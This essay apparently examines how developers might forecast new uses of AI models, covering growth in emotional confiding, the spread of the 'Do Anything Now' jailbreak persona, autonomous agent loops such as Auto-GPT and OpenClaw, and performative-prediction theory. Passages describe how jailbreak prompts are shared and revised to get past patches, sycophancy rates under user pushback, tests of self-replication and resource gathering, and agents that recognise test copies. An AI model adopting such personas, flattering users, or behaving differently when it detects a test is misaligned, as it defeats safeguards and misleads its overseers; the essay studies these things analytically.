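Confiding in chatbots seems to have grown slowly, and some of the growth seems to have come from existing users changing their habits. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, covering more than 200,000 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves rose from a few percent to about a fifth. Among 449 long-term users, the share rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, which were typically 20 months apart. It rose for 81% of these users.

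This is some of the best evidence that individuals change what they use a chatbot for, because the arrival of new users can't explain the change. It doesn't show how much of the change came from better models and how much from people getting used to ChatGPT. The category is also much wider than therapy, since it includes greetings and religious reflection. The participants were people who do small paid tasks online. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found a similar pattern, with self-expression much more visible in 2025.

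If the increase was steady, it was about 0.7 points a month. A two-week trial would have shown a change of about a third of a point, which would have been too small to notice.

Replay could have handled this growth fairly well. Conversations about personal troubles were in the logs from early on, and a developer who replayed recent ones would have seen how a new model answered them. Replay is weaker where harm builds up over time. Anthropic found that long coaching or counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, although the person had come for something else. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* says that some risks become clear only from subtle signals spread across many messages. A grader that checks one reply at a time could therefore approve every reply in a conversation that gradually makes the person dependent on the model.

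Users' reactions also affect how the model responds. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user didn't. Users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships, 25% of which contained some sycophancy. Replay can't show how a user would push back against the new model's advice, or whether the model would then become sycophantic.

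A user simulator can disagree with the model, and a researcher who remembered Colby could easily have told it to play a lonely person. Simulating someone who returns every night for a year and gradually stops calling friends would have been much harder.

Trials with real people did reveal this use, at least when participants could choose what to talk about. There were early signs of it with GPT-4o, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants got an engaging voice version of ChatGPT. Among people free to choose their topics, those with this version were significantly more likely to make small talk. Watching colleagues, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, would probably not have revealed this use, because nearly two-thirds of the young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots had never told anyone about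 it.

### The "Do Anything Now" character

Jailbreak personas, by contrast, spread quickly and in public. A jailbreak persona is a character that a user asks a chatbot to play in the hope that it will answer questions it normally refuses. The best known is called Do Anything Now, or DAN, and Reddit users were sharing it within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Some users only wanted to play. In one exchange described in *Interrogating AI*, a user asked the supposedly unrestricted character to name its biggest pet peeve, and the chatbot answered that it was people who don't follow the rules.

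In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced how such prompts spread. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared up to December 2023 on Reddit, Discord (a chat service organised into private groups) and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. Of these, 1,405 (9%) were jailbreaks. This percentage doesn't show how common jailbreaking was, because the researchers deliberately searched places where people exchanged such prompts.

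Most of the contributors were amateurs, and 79% of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks shared only one. But 28 accounts kept revising and posting prompts for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 versions over 250 days and moved on to newer models as they appeared.

Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts into 131 families with similar wording. The 120 families with fewer than nine prompts lasted 42 days and involved two accounts on average, while the 11 larger families lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts on average. People tried prompts, reported in the comments whether they worked, and copied and altered the ones that did. The urn model of Tria and colleagues has a similar pattern.

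The earliest DAN prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. Prompts usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after Reddit or Discord. One family of prompts took more than 100 days to spread beyond Discord because its users asked one another not to post it publicly, where developers might see it. The original DAN family disappeared from the collection after October 2023, and Shen and colleagues think this may be because OpenAI kept patching the model. Its successors were longer and more elaborate, and the average length of jailbreak prompts peaked in the months when OpenAI released more secure versions.

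The patches partly worked. On the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, 39 of the 55 prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time, compared with an average success rate of 68.5% on a version from March. But revised versions of the old prompts could still get past the safeguards. Jailbreaking has since become much harder in some areas. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that its experts took more than seven hours to get around the safeguards of one recent model, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. They had still found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tested.

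People had predicted that users would try to jailbreak chatbots. In March 2016, Twitter users took less than a day to get Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist messages. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Anthropic researchers published a study of nearly 39,000 attempts by paid testers to make the company's models misbehave. They also reported that asking a model to play a malicious character could get around its training. By then, OpenAI had also seen people use GPT-3 for racist role-play. But nobody seems to have forecast that thousands of people would treat jailbreaking as a shared hobby. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months.

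Replaying the logs would have made the new model look safer from jailbreaks than it was. People write each jailbreak prompt to get past a particular safeguard, so the recorded prompts reflect the old model's weaknesses. If the developer has just patched those weaknesses, very few of the prompts will succeed in replay, but the success rate after release will rise as people revise them. Lucas made much the same point about economic policy, where people also change their behavior in response to new rules, and jailbreak users may adapt within days.

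Successful jailbreak prompts may also go unnoticed in ordinary logs. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to harmless requests for games and stories, which makes them hard to pick out by topic.

A simulated user told to keep trying to get around refusals would have been more useful than replay, because it could respond to the patched model. A trial with randomly chosen users would have been a poor way to find the people who invent jailbreaks. Of the 2.3 million accounts in the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit, 147 published jailbreaks. If that ratio held elsewhere, a developer would need about 47,000 random users to have a 95% chance of including someone who publishes them. Many more people presumably used jailbreaks than published them, but Anthropic's experience suggests that paying people to attack the model is far more efficient than a random trial.

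### Loops that ran before the models were ready

The third case is automated agents. Chatbots normally stopped after each reply and waited for a person. On 30 March 2023, 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a program that kept GPT-4 working without a person replying at each step. The user typed a goal, and the program had GPT-4 break it into steps, carry one out, read the result and choose the next. Within days, the investor Yohei Nakajima released a similar program called BabyAGI. Auto-GPT soon became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

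It worked badly. The program often repeated itself, lost track of the goal or ran up a bill without finishing anything. Simple arithmetic helps explain why. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and can't recover from mistakes, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*:

| Steps in the job | 95% reliable at each step | 99.5% reliable at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 98% |
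| 20 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 61% |

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time looks impressive in conversation but is almost useless for a long job. GPT-4o still had this problem in August 2024. OpenAI reports in its system card that the model completed none of 100 trials of tasks that required it to act autonomously to copy itself or obtain resources. It managed some individual steps but often got stuck on simple errors. A use that people had tried and abandoned could therefore suddenly become worthwhile as reliability steadily improved.

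OpenAI had foreseen such loops before anyone released Auto-GPT. While testing GPT-4, it gave access to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which put the model in a simple loop that let it run code and pass work to copies of itself. The testers wanted to know whether the model could spread and gather resources without help, and found it ineffective. They correctly judged that it wasn't ready for this kind of use, but they could not easily have learned from the test how many people would try it anyway.

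Replaying ChatGPT conversations would not have shown automated agents running in loops, because no person writes the next message in a loop. Most user simulators would also miss these loops, since they imitate a person taking turns with the model. Signs of them were in the API traffic of outside developers, who were already chaining model calls together in 2022. Williams and colleagues left API traffic out of their later replay study.

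### OpenClaw and Moltbook

By the time agents became reliable enough for ordinary jobs, there was already plenty of evidence of how people would use them. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released an agent in November 2025 that ran on the user's own computer and took instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. He renamed it twice in the last week of January 2026, settling on OpenClaw. By then it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site's equivalent of likes. Auto-GPT had come out almost three years earlier, and people had already been using Claude Code for much more than code.

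On 28 January, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. It soon listed 1.5 million agents. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, got into its poorly protected database and found that about 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of about 88 each. They also found that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent. Humans may therefore have written some of the posts that people took as evidence of what agents do among themselves.

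Even Moltbook had precursors. In 2019, a Reddit user set up a forum in which versions of GPT-2 posted and replied to one another, and Park and colleagues' simulated communities followed in 2022. The important difference was that many of Moltbook's agents could read their owners' files and use their accounts. Simon Willison had warned in June 2025 that an agent is easy to exploit if it can read private data, sees text written by strangers and can send information out. An OpenClaw agent reading Moltbook could meet all three conditions.

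A small trial would probably have revealed OpenClaw's appeal, because Steinberger was in effect a lead user who built what he wanted for himself. It would not have revealed Moltbook, which was interesting only because thousands of people joined at once. A synthetic population of agents would have been the closest match to Moltbook, and researchers had already built several such populations. But somebody would still have had to think of giving the agents a forum and access to their owners' accounts.

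### The three cases compared

| | Therapy and companionship | Jailbreak personas | Automated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind predicted? | Yes, in 1966 | Yes, by August 2022 | Yes, and tested before GPT-4's release |
| Scale predicted? | Partly; Colby expected many patients, but OpenAI was slow to prepare | Apparently not | Enthusiasts expected it too soon |
| Earlier traces? | ELIZA, Replika, early posts about ChatGPT | Tay, role-play with GPT-3 | Chained model calls; later, Auto-GPT itself |
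| Time to spread | About two years, gradually | Weeks | Weeks to try, almost three years to catch on |
| Replay | Shows bad replies, misses growing dependence | Tests old prompts only | Misses loops in chat logs |
| User simulator | Useful if somebody gives it the need | Useful if it keeps trying | Mostly unsuitable |
| Small trial | Showed the kind, not the scale | Works with hired attackers | Would suit OpenClaw, not Moltbook |

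None of these uses was a complete surprise, but developers lacked a good estimate of how many people would take them up and when. This weakens the strongest pessimistic view, that nobody can describe a new use in advance. It gives little support to conversation replay, because most of the early predictions came from people thinking about human needs or deliberately attacking a model rather than from studying past conversations.

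The timing of new uses is hard to predict even in hindsight. Companionship grew over months and jailbreaks within weeks, while agents attracted many people long before they worked. A rule such as "expect new uses three months after a release" would have failed in all three cases.

### Predicted uses that never came

Therapy, jailbreak personas and automated agents make prediction look easier than it is. These cases are famous because people did start using models in these ways, and anyone who looks for early warnings of a famous event will usually find some. A fair test would also count the predictions that failed.

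Many predictions about how people would use new technology have not been borne out. In 2018, the consulting firm OC&C forecast that Americans would spend $40 billion a year through voice shopping by 2022. Later that year, the news site The Information reported that only about 2% of people with an Alexa device had bought anything by voice that year. Most people asked their speakers for music and the weather. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it for fake news and other deception. When it released the model nine months later, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

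Other predictions are hard to score because they may be early rather than wrong. In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins that let people book travel and order groceries through ChatGPT. It closed them about a year later, then launched a similar set of apps in 2025. Colby's forecast would have looked like a failure in 1990. Whether a prediction counts as wrong depends on how long it is given to come true, and a developer preparing for the next release can't wait decades to find out.

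Two measures separate the part of the record that these cases cover from the part they leave out:

recall = predicted uses that appeared / all new uses that appeared

precision = predicted uses that appeared / all predicted uses

The three cases are evidence only about recall, the share of new uses that forecasters predicted. Suppose forecasters list 300 possible uses, 20 new uses appear, and 15 of those were on the list. Recall is 75%, but precision, the share of predictions that came true, is only 5%. A developer who prepared for every use on the list would have prepared for 285 that never appeared.

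How much wrong predictions matter depends on how a developer prepares for them. Testing takes little effort, so a developer can work from a list of predictions that is mostly wrong. OpenAI's test for emotional reliance would have been worth having in August 2024 even if very few people had gone on to confide in ChatGPT. But restrictions such as OpenAI's early caps on the length of GPT-3's output limit users every day, whether or not the predicted misuse occurs.

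Nobody seems to have calculated what share of predictions about chatbots came true. Old system cards would be a reasonable place to start, since they have publication dates and list hazards before anyone knows which will matter. The GPT-4o card's passage on emotional reliance also says that long use could change social norms, because the model lets people interrupt it whenever they like. People now often cite the warning about emotional reliance, but hardly anyone remembers the one about social norms.

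## Whether users can adapt as fast as models change

Confiding in chatbots and leaving agents to work alone took years to become common, while developers now release new models every few months. People need calendar time to find out what a model is good for, and the developer may replace it before they have finished. The data on their behaviour then comes from people who were still learning to use a model that has since been replaced. How much this harms a forecast depends on how strongly and how quickly people react to a new model.

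### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a borrower to default will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. When predictions change people's behaviour, developers usually retrain the model on newer data. But the retrained model changes behaviour again, so the newer data soon go out of date too. Perdomo and colleagues worked out the conditions under which repeated retraining stops changing the model.

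Let *θ* be a model's settings and *D*(*θ*) the mix of data that people produce once the model is in use. For a chatbot, *D*(*θ*) would be its use distribution. In each round, the developer chooses the settings that would have given the smallest average error on the latest data. A model is a stable point if it already has the smallest average error on the data that results from its own use, so this procedure leaves it unchanged.

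The sensitivity of users, *ε*, limits how far their behaviour can move when the model changes:

distance between *D*(*θ*) and *D*(*θ*′) ≤ *ε* × distance between *θ* and *θ*′

To measure the distance between two mixes of data, Perdomo and colleagues treat each as a heap of earth and calculate the least work needed to turn one heap into the other. If *ε* is zero, people behave the same way whatever the model does, and conversation replay has nothing to fear from adaptation. Retraining is certain to settle at a single stable point if

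*ε* < *γ* / *β*

Here *γ* is the least curvature of the error around its lowest point, and *β* is the fastest rate at which the error's slope can change as the settings or the data change. When the error is a squared difference between two numbers, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is that *ε* is below 1, meaning that people must change less than the model does. Above that limit, retraining never settles in some cases.

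A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. If people come to a chatbot for its flattery and the developer retrains it to please them, this loop could stabilize with a very flattering chatbot.

### An example with one number

Suppose a developer tunes a chatbot for jobs of a certain length, *θ*, in hours. After each release, the developer looks at the jobs people actually brought and retunes the model to their average length. People respond according to this rule:

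job length = 1 + 0.5 × *θ*

Users bring one-hour jobs to the first model, for which *θ* is 0, and lengthen them by half an hour for every hour that the developer adds. The table compares two simulators, one built by the developer from the first model's users and never changed, and the other rebuilt after every release.

| Release | Model's setting | Real job length | Error of the frozen simulator | Error of the rebuilt simulator |
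|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | | |
| Second | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| In the long run | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The stable point is 2, where the setting and the job length match. The frozen simulator keeps predicting one-hour jobs, which end up being half the true length. The rebuilt simulator improves with every release, roughly as supporters of replay expect.

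If the sensitivity is 1.2 instead of 0.5, job lengths keep growing, from 1 hour to 2.2, 3.64 and then 5.37. The rebuilt simulator's error also grows, from 1.2 hours to 1.44 and then 1.73. In reality, something outside the formula, such as the price, would presumably stop the growth.

A loop can also settle too slowly to be very useful. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the stable point is 10, and the model takes 22 rounds of retuning to get nine-tenths of the way there, compared with four rounds at a sensitivity of 0.5. At one release every three months, 22 rounds take five and a half years, while four take one year.

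### What the example leaves out

The example's most important omission is new kinds of use. People in it can bring longer or shorter jobs, but they can't start doing something else. The general theory allows for new uses because the data could be any text, but the developer would still need a value for *ε* and couldn't estimate it from past releases if none of them made the new use possible.

New uses may also start abruptly. People might ignore an agent that fails half the time and adopt it quickly once it fails only one time in fifty. At such a threshold, a tiny change in the model produces a large change in people's behaviour, and no finite *ε* can bound it. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 when the model's setting is below one half and 0 otherwise. If a developer keeps refitting the model to the latest outcome, the setting will switch between 0 and 1 forever.

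The developer can get around this problem with a random mixture of models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that such a mixture can be stable however people react, even though a single stable model may not exist when people react strongly, or may be impractically hard to find. In the threshold case, the developer could fit each model to all past outcomes instead of only the latest. The settings would then hover around one half, and over time no single alternative would have done noticeably better on the data that the mixture produced. This helps a forecaster less, because the outcome still jumps between 0 and 1 from one release to the next.

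In both papers, the model changes only because the data changes. AI models improve mostly for other reasons, such as more computing power or better training methods. If the setting in the example doubled with every release regardless of what users did, job lengths would keep growing at any sensitivity above zero.

### Users who need time to catch up

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a given model always produces the same behaviour, whenever the developer deploys it. That leaves no room for habit. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let people's behaviour depend on what they did before as well as on the model. In one of their examples,

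new behaviour = 1 + *ε* × old behaviour + *ε* × *θ*

The developer sets *θ* equal to the old behaviour, so the two terms add up to 2*ε* times the old behaviour, and *ε* must be below one half, rather than below 1, for behaviour to settle. The sensitivity *ε* in the chatbot example was exactly one half, so with this kind of habit, job lengths would rise by an hour after every release and never settle.

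I'm not sure chatbot users are much like this, though.

The formula adds old habits to users' reaction to the new model, but habit may only delay that reaction. Another of Brown and colleagues' examples represents delay better. In it, a fixed share of behaviour adjusts to the new model after each release, and the rest stays as it was. The stable point doesn't change, but the loop takes longer to reach it. If a fifth of behaviour adjusts each time, the chatbot example needs 22 rounds instead of four to get nine-tenths of the way there.

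That share depends on how long the developer waits between releases. Suppose people take a year on average to work out what a new model is good for, and that those who haven't yet done so are equally likely to manage it in any month. The share who have caught up after *T* months is

share = 1 − exp(−*T* / 12)

This comes to 63% if the next model arrives after a year, 22% if after three months, and 8% if after one month.

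As a remedy, Brown and colleagues consider leaving each model in place until users' behaviour settles before retraining it. When some groups react later than others, this reaches a stable point after about as many rounds of use as retraining more often would, but with less retraining. Waiting would also give a simulator better data, from people who had learned to use the model. But a company that waits a year to retrain may lose customers to competitors that update sooner.

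*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Zou and Ying, 2021) proposes a method for estimating where behaviour will settle before it gets there. The algorithm is more elaborate, but a simple extrapolation conveys the idea. If average job lengths under an unchanged model are 1, 1.25 and 1.44 hours in three successive months, each increase is about three-quarters of the one before, and the average is heading for 2 hours. A chatbot developer could try this with any use that has begun to grow, but not with one that nobody has started.

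Some adaptation happens too quickly for frequent releases to disrupt it. In the image-prompt experiment, people wrote longer prompts for the better model within 25 minutes. Frequent releases are more of a problem for habits that take months to form, such as confiding in a chatbot or letting an agent work unsupervised.

### The pace of improvement

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. If the pace holds, time horizons will be about three times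 as long in six months and ten times as long in a year. They would be 47 times as long after 20 months, the typical period in which long-term ChatGPT users came to express themselves more.

People who study these trends for a living have underestimated them. In January 2026, the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, and Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That model was released only two and a half months after the previous record holder.

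That estimate was very uncertain, ranging from about 5 to 66 hours, but the pace at which time horizons grow is easier to measure than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

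Benchmarks may still exaggerate how fast models improve for users. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. Tasks that models complete 80% of the time were 33 times as long in the benchmark-based estimates as in OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. The length in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If real work is the better measure, people have more time to adapt than METR's doubling time suggests. But part of the gap may exist because users are still adapting, since a model is less likely to finish a long job for someone who hasn't yet learned how to describe one.

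Progress may also be speeding up. In a review of Anthropic, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can slow the changes the public sees by not releasing its strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources and reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI told her it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

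AI companies took smaller steps in this direction over the summer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of the cybersecurity risks it might pose.

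While a model stays inside the company, the developer learns nothing from the public about how people would use it. The public also faces a larger jump in capability when the model or its successor is released. At METR's doubling time, models released every three months can each complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the previous one could, while a model released after a year's gap can complete tasks ten times as long.

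In the chatbot example, if the developer keeps the second and third models internal and then releases the fourth, public job lengths go from 1 hour to 1.875 hours. A simulator rebuilt from the latest public data is wrong by 0.875 hours, the same as the frozen one, because that data still comes from the first model. If the developer had released every model in turn, the rebuilt simulator would have been wrong by 0.125 hours.

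New uses are harder to anticipate than this arithmetic suggests. If there had been an intermediate model, a few people might have made clumsy attempts at a new use, giving the developer real examples to replay.

The intervening releases also affect the habits people bring to the next one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the version of the theory that includes habits as a decision process in which each deployed model changes the state the next one starts from. People who have used the same chatbot for a year will have learned to use it well, so their conversations will reflect more settled habits. But they may also be more attached to their old ways of working, like the MIT staff who made new software behave like the version it replaced.

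### When staff and agents are the users

If only a company's staff and its AI agents use a model, however, a forecast has to predict only their behaviour, which the company can record from the first day. OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding sessions already works this way. Such a forecast is useful because even an unreleased model can do harm. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and she reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious safety incidents.

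The reply is weaker if the agents change along with the model. When one agent hands part of a job to another, it writes the request that a person would otherwise have written, so a company that upgrades its agents suddenly replaces many of its users. The recorded requests came from the old agents, and the new ones may divide a job differently, ask for more at once or check the results less often. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, changing the model that played the customer shifted the results, though those models were playing a role rather than passing on real work.

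But a developer can run the new agents before deployment, which it can't do with people. It can give them the goals that staff recently gave the old agents, let them work in an isolated copy of the company's systems, and collect the requests they send one another. This measures part of *w*_new in the rate formula directly, instead of using *w*_old in its place. Agents also adapt with much less delay than people. If agents wrote 80% of requests and adjusted at once, while people initially made only a fifth of their eventual adjustment, 84% of the eventual change would be visible immediately.

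This seems to me the best case for simulated deployment anywhere in the debate, but it has limits.

The agents may behave differently if they recognise that the copy is a test, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's coding replays. Staff still choose the goals and will need time to learn what the new agents can do. The loop may also run faster than with people. If agents' work becomes training data for the next model, which then runs the next agents, the model and its users change together, and nothing guarantees that their sensitivity is below 1.

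### From staff to the public

Internal use is a weaker guide to public use if the company later releases the model. It can give early warning of some uses, as it did with Claude Code. It is probably most informative about office work, coding, and how the model behaves over long jobs. It will reveal much less about people who want companionship, medical advice or help with a fraud, because employees are unlikely to ask for these on a system their employer records.

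Long internal use could make employees' behavior a worse predictor of how the public will use a model in the first weeks after release. After a year with the model, employees know when to trust it and when to step in. Members of the public would be new to it and might approve actions that an experienced employee would stop.

Outsiders would also lose their means of checking. Much of what independent researchers know about jailbreaks and emotional support comes from conversations they collected from the public. With an internal model, the company holds the only record and decides who sees it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material.

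Companies can also release a model partially. OpenAI decided to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The public could then start finding uses for its other abilities. Mills describes another option, in which companies keep their strongest models internal and outsiders reach them only through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. Those products would produce real feedback, but mainly about uses their designers had already thought of. Customers would have no way to try a use like growing tomatoes, as one did with Claude Code.
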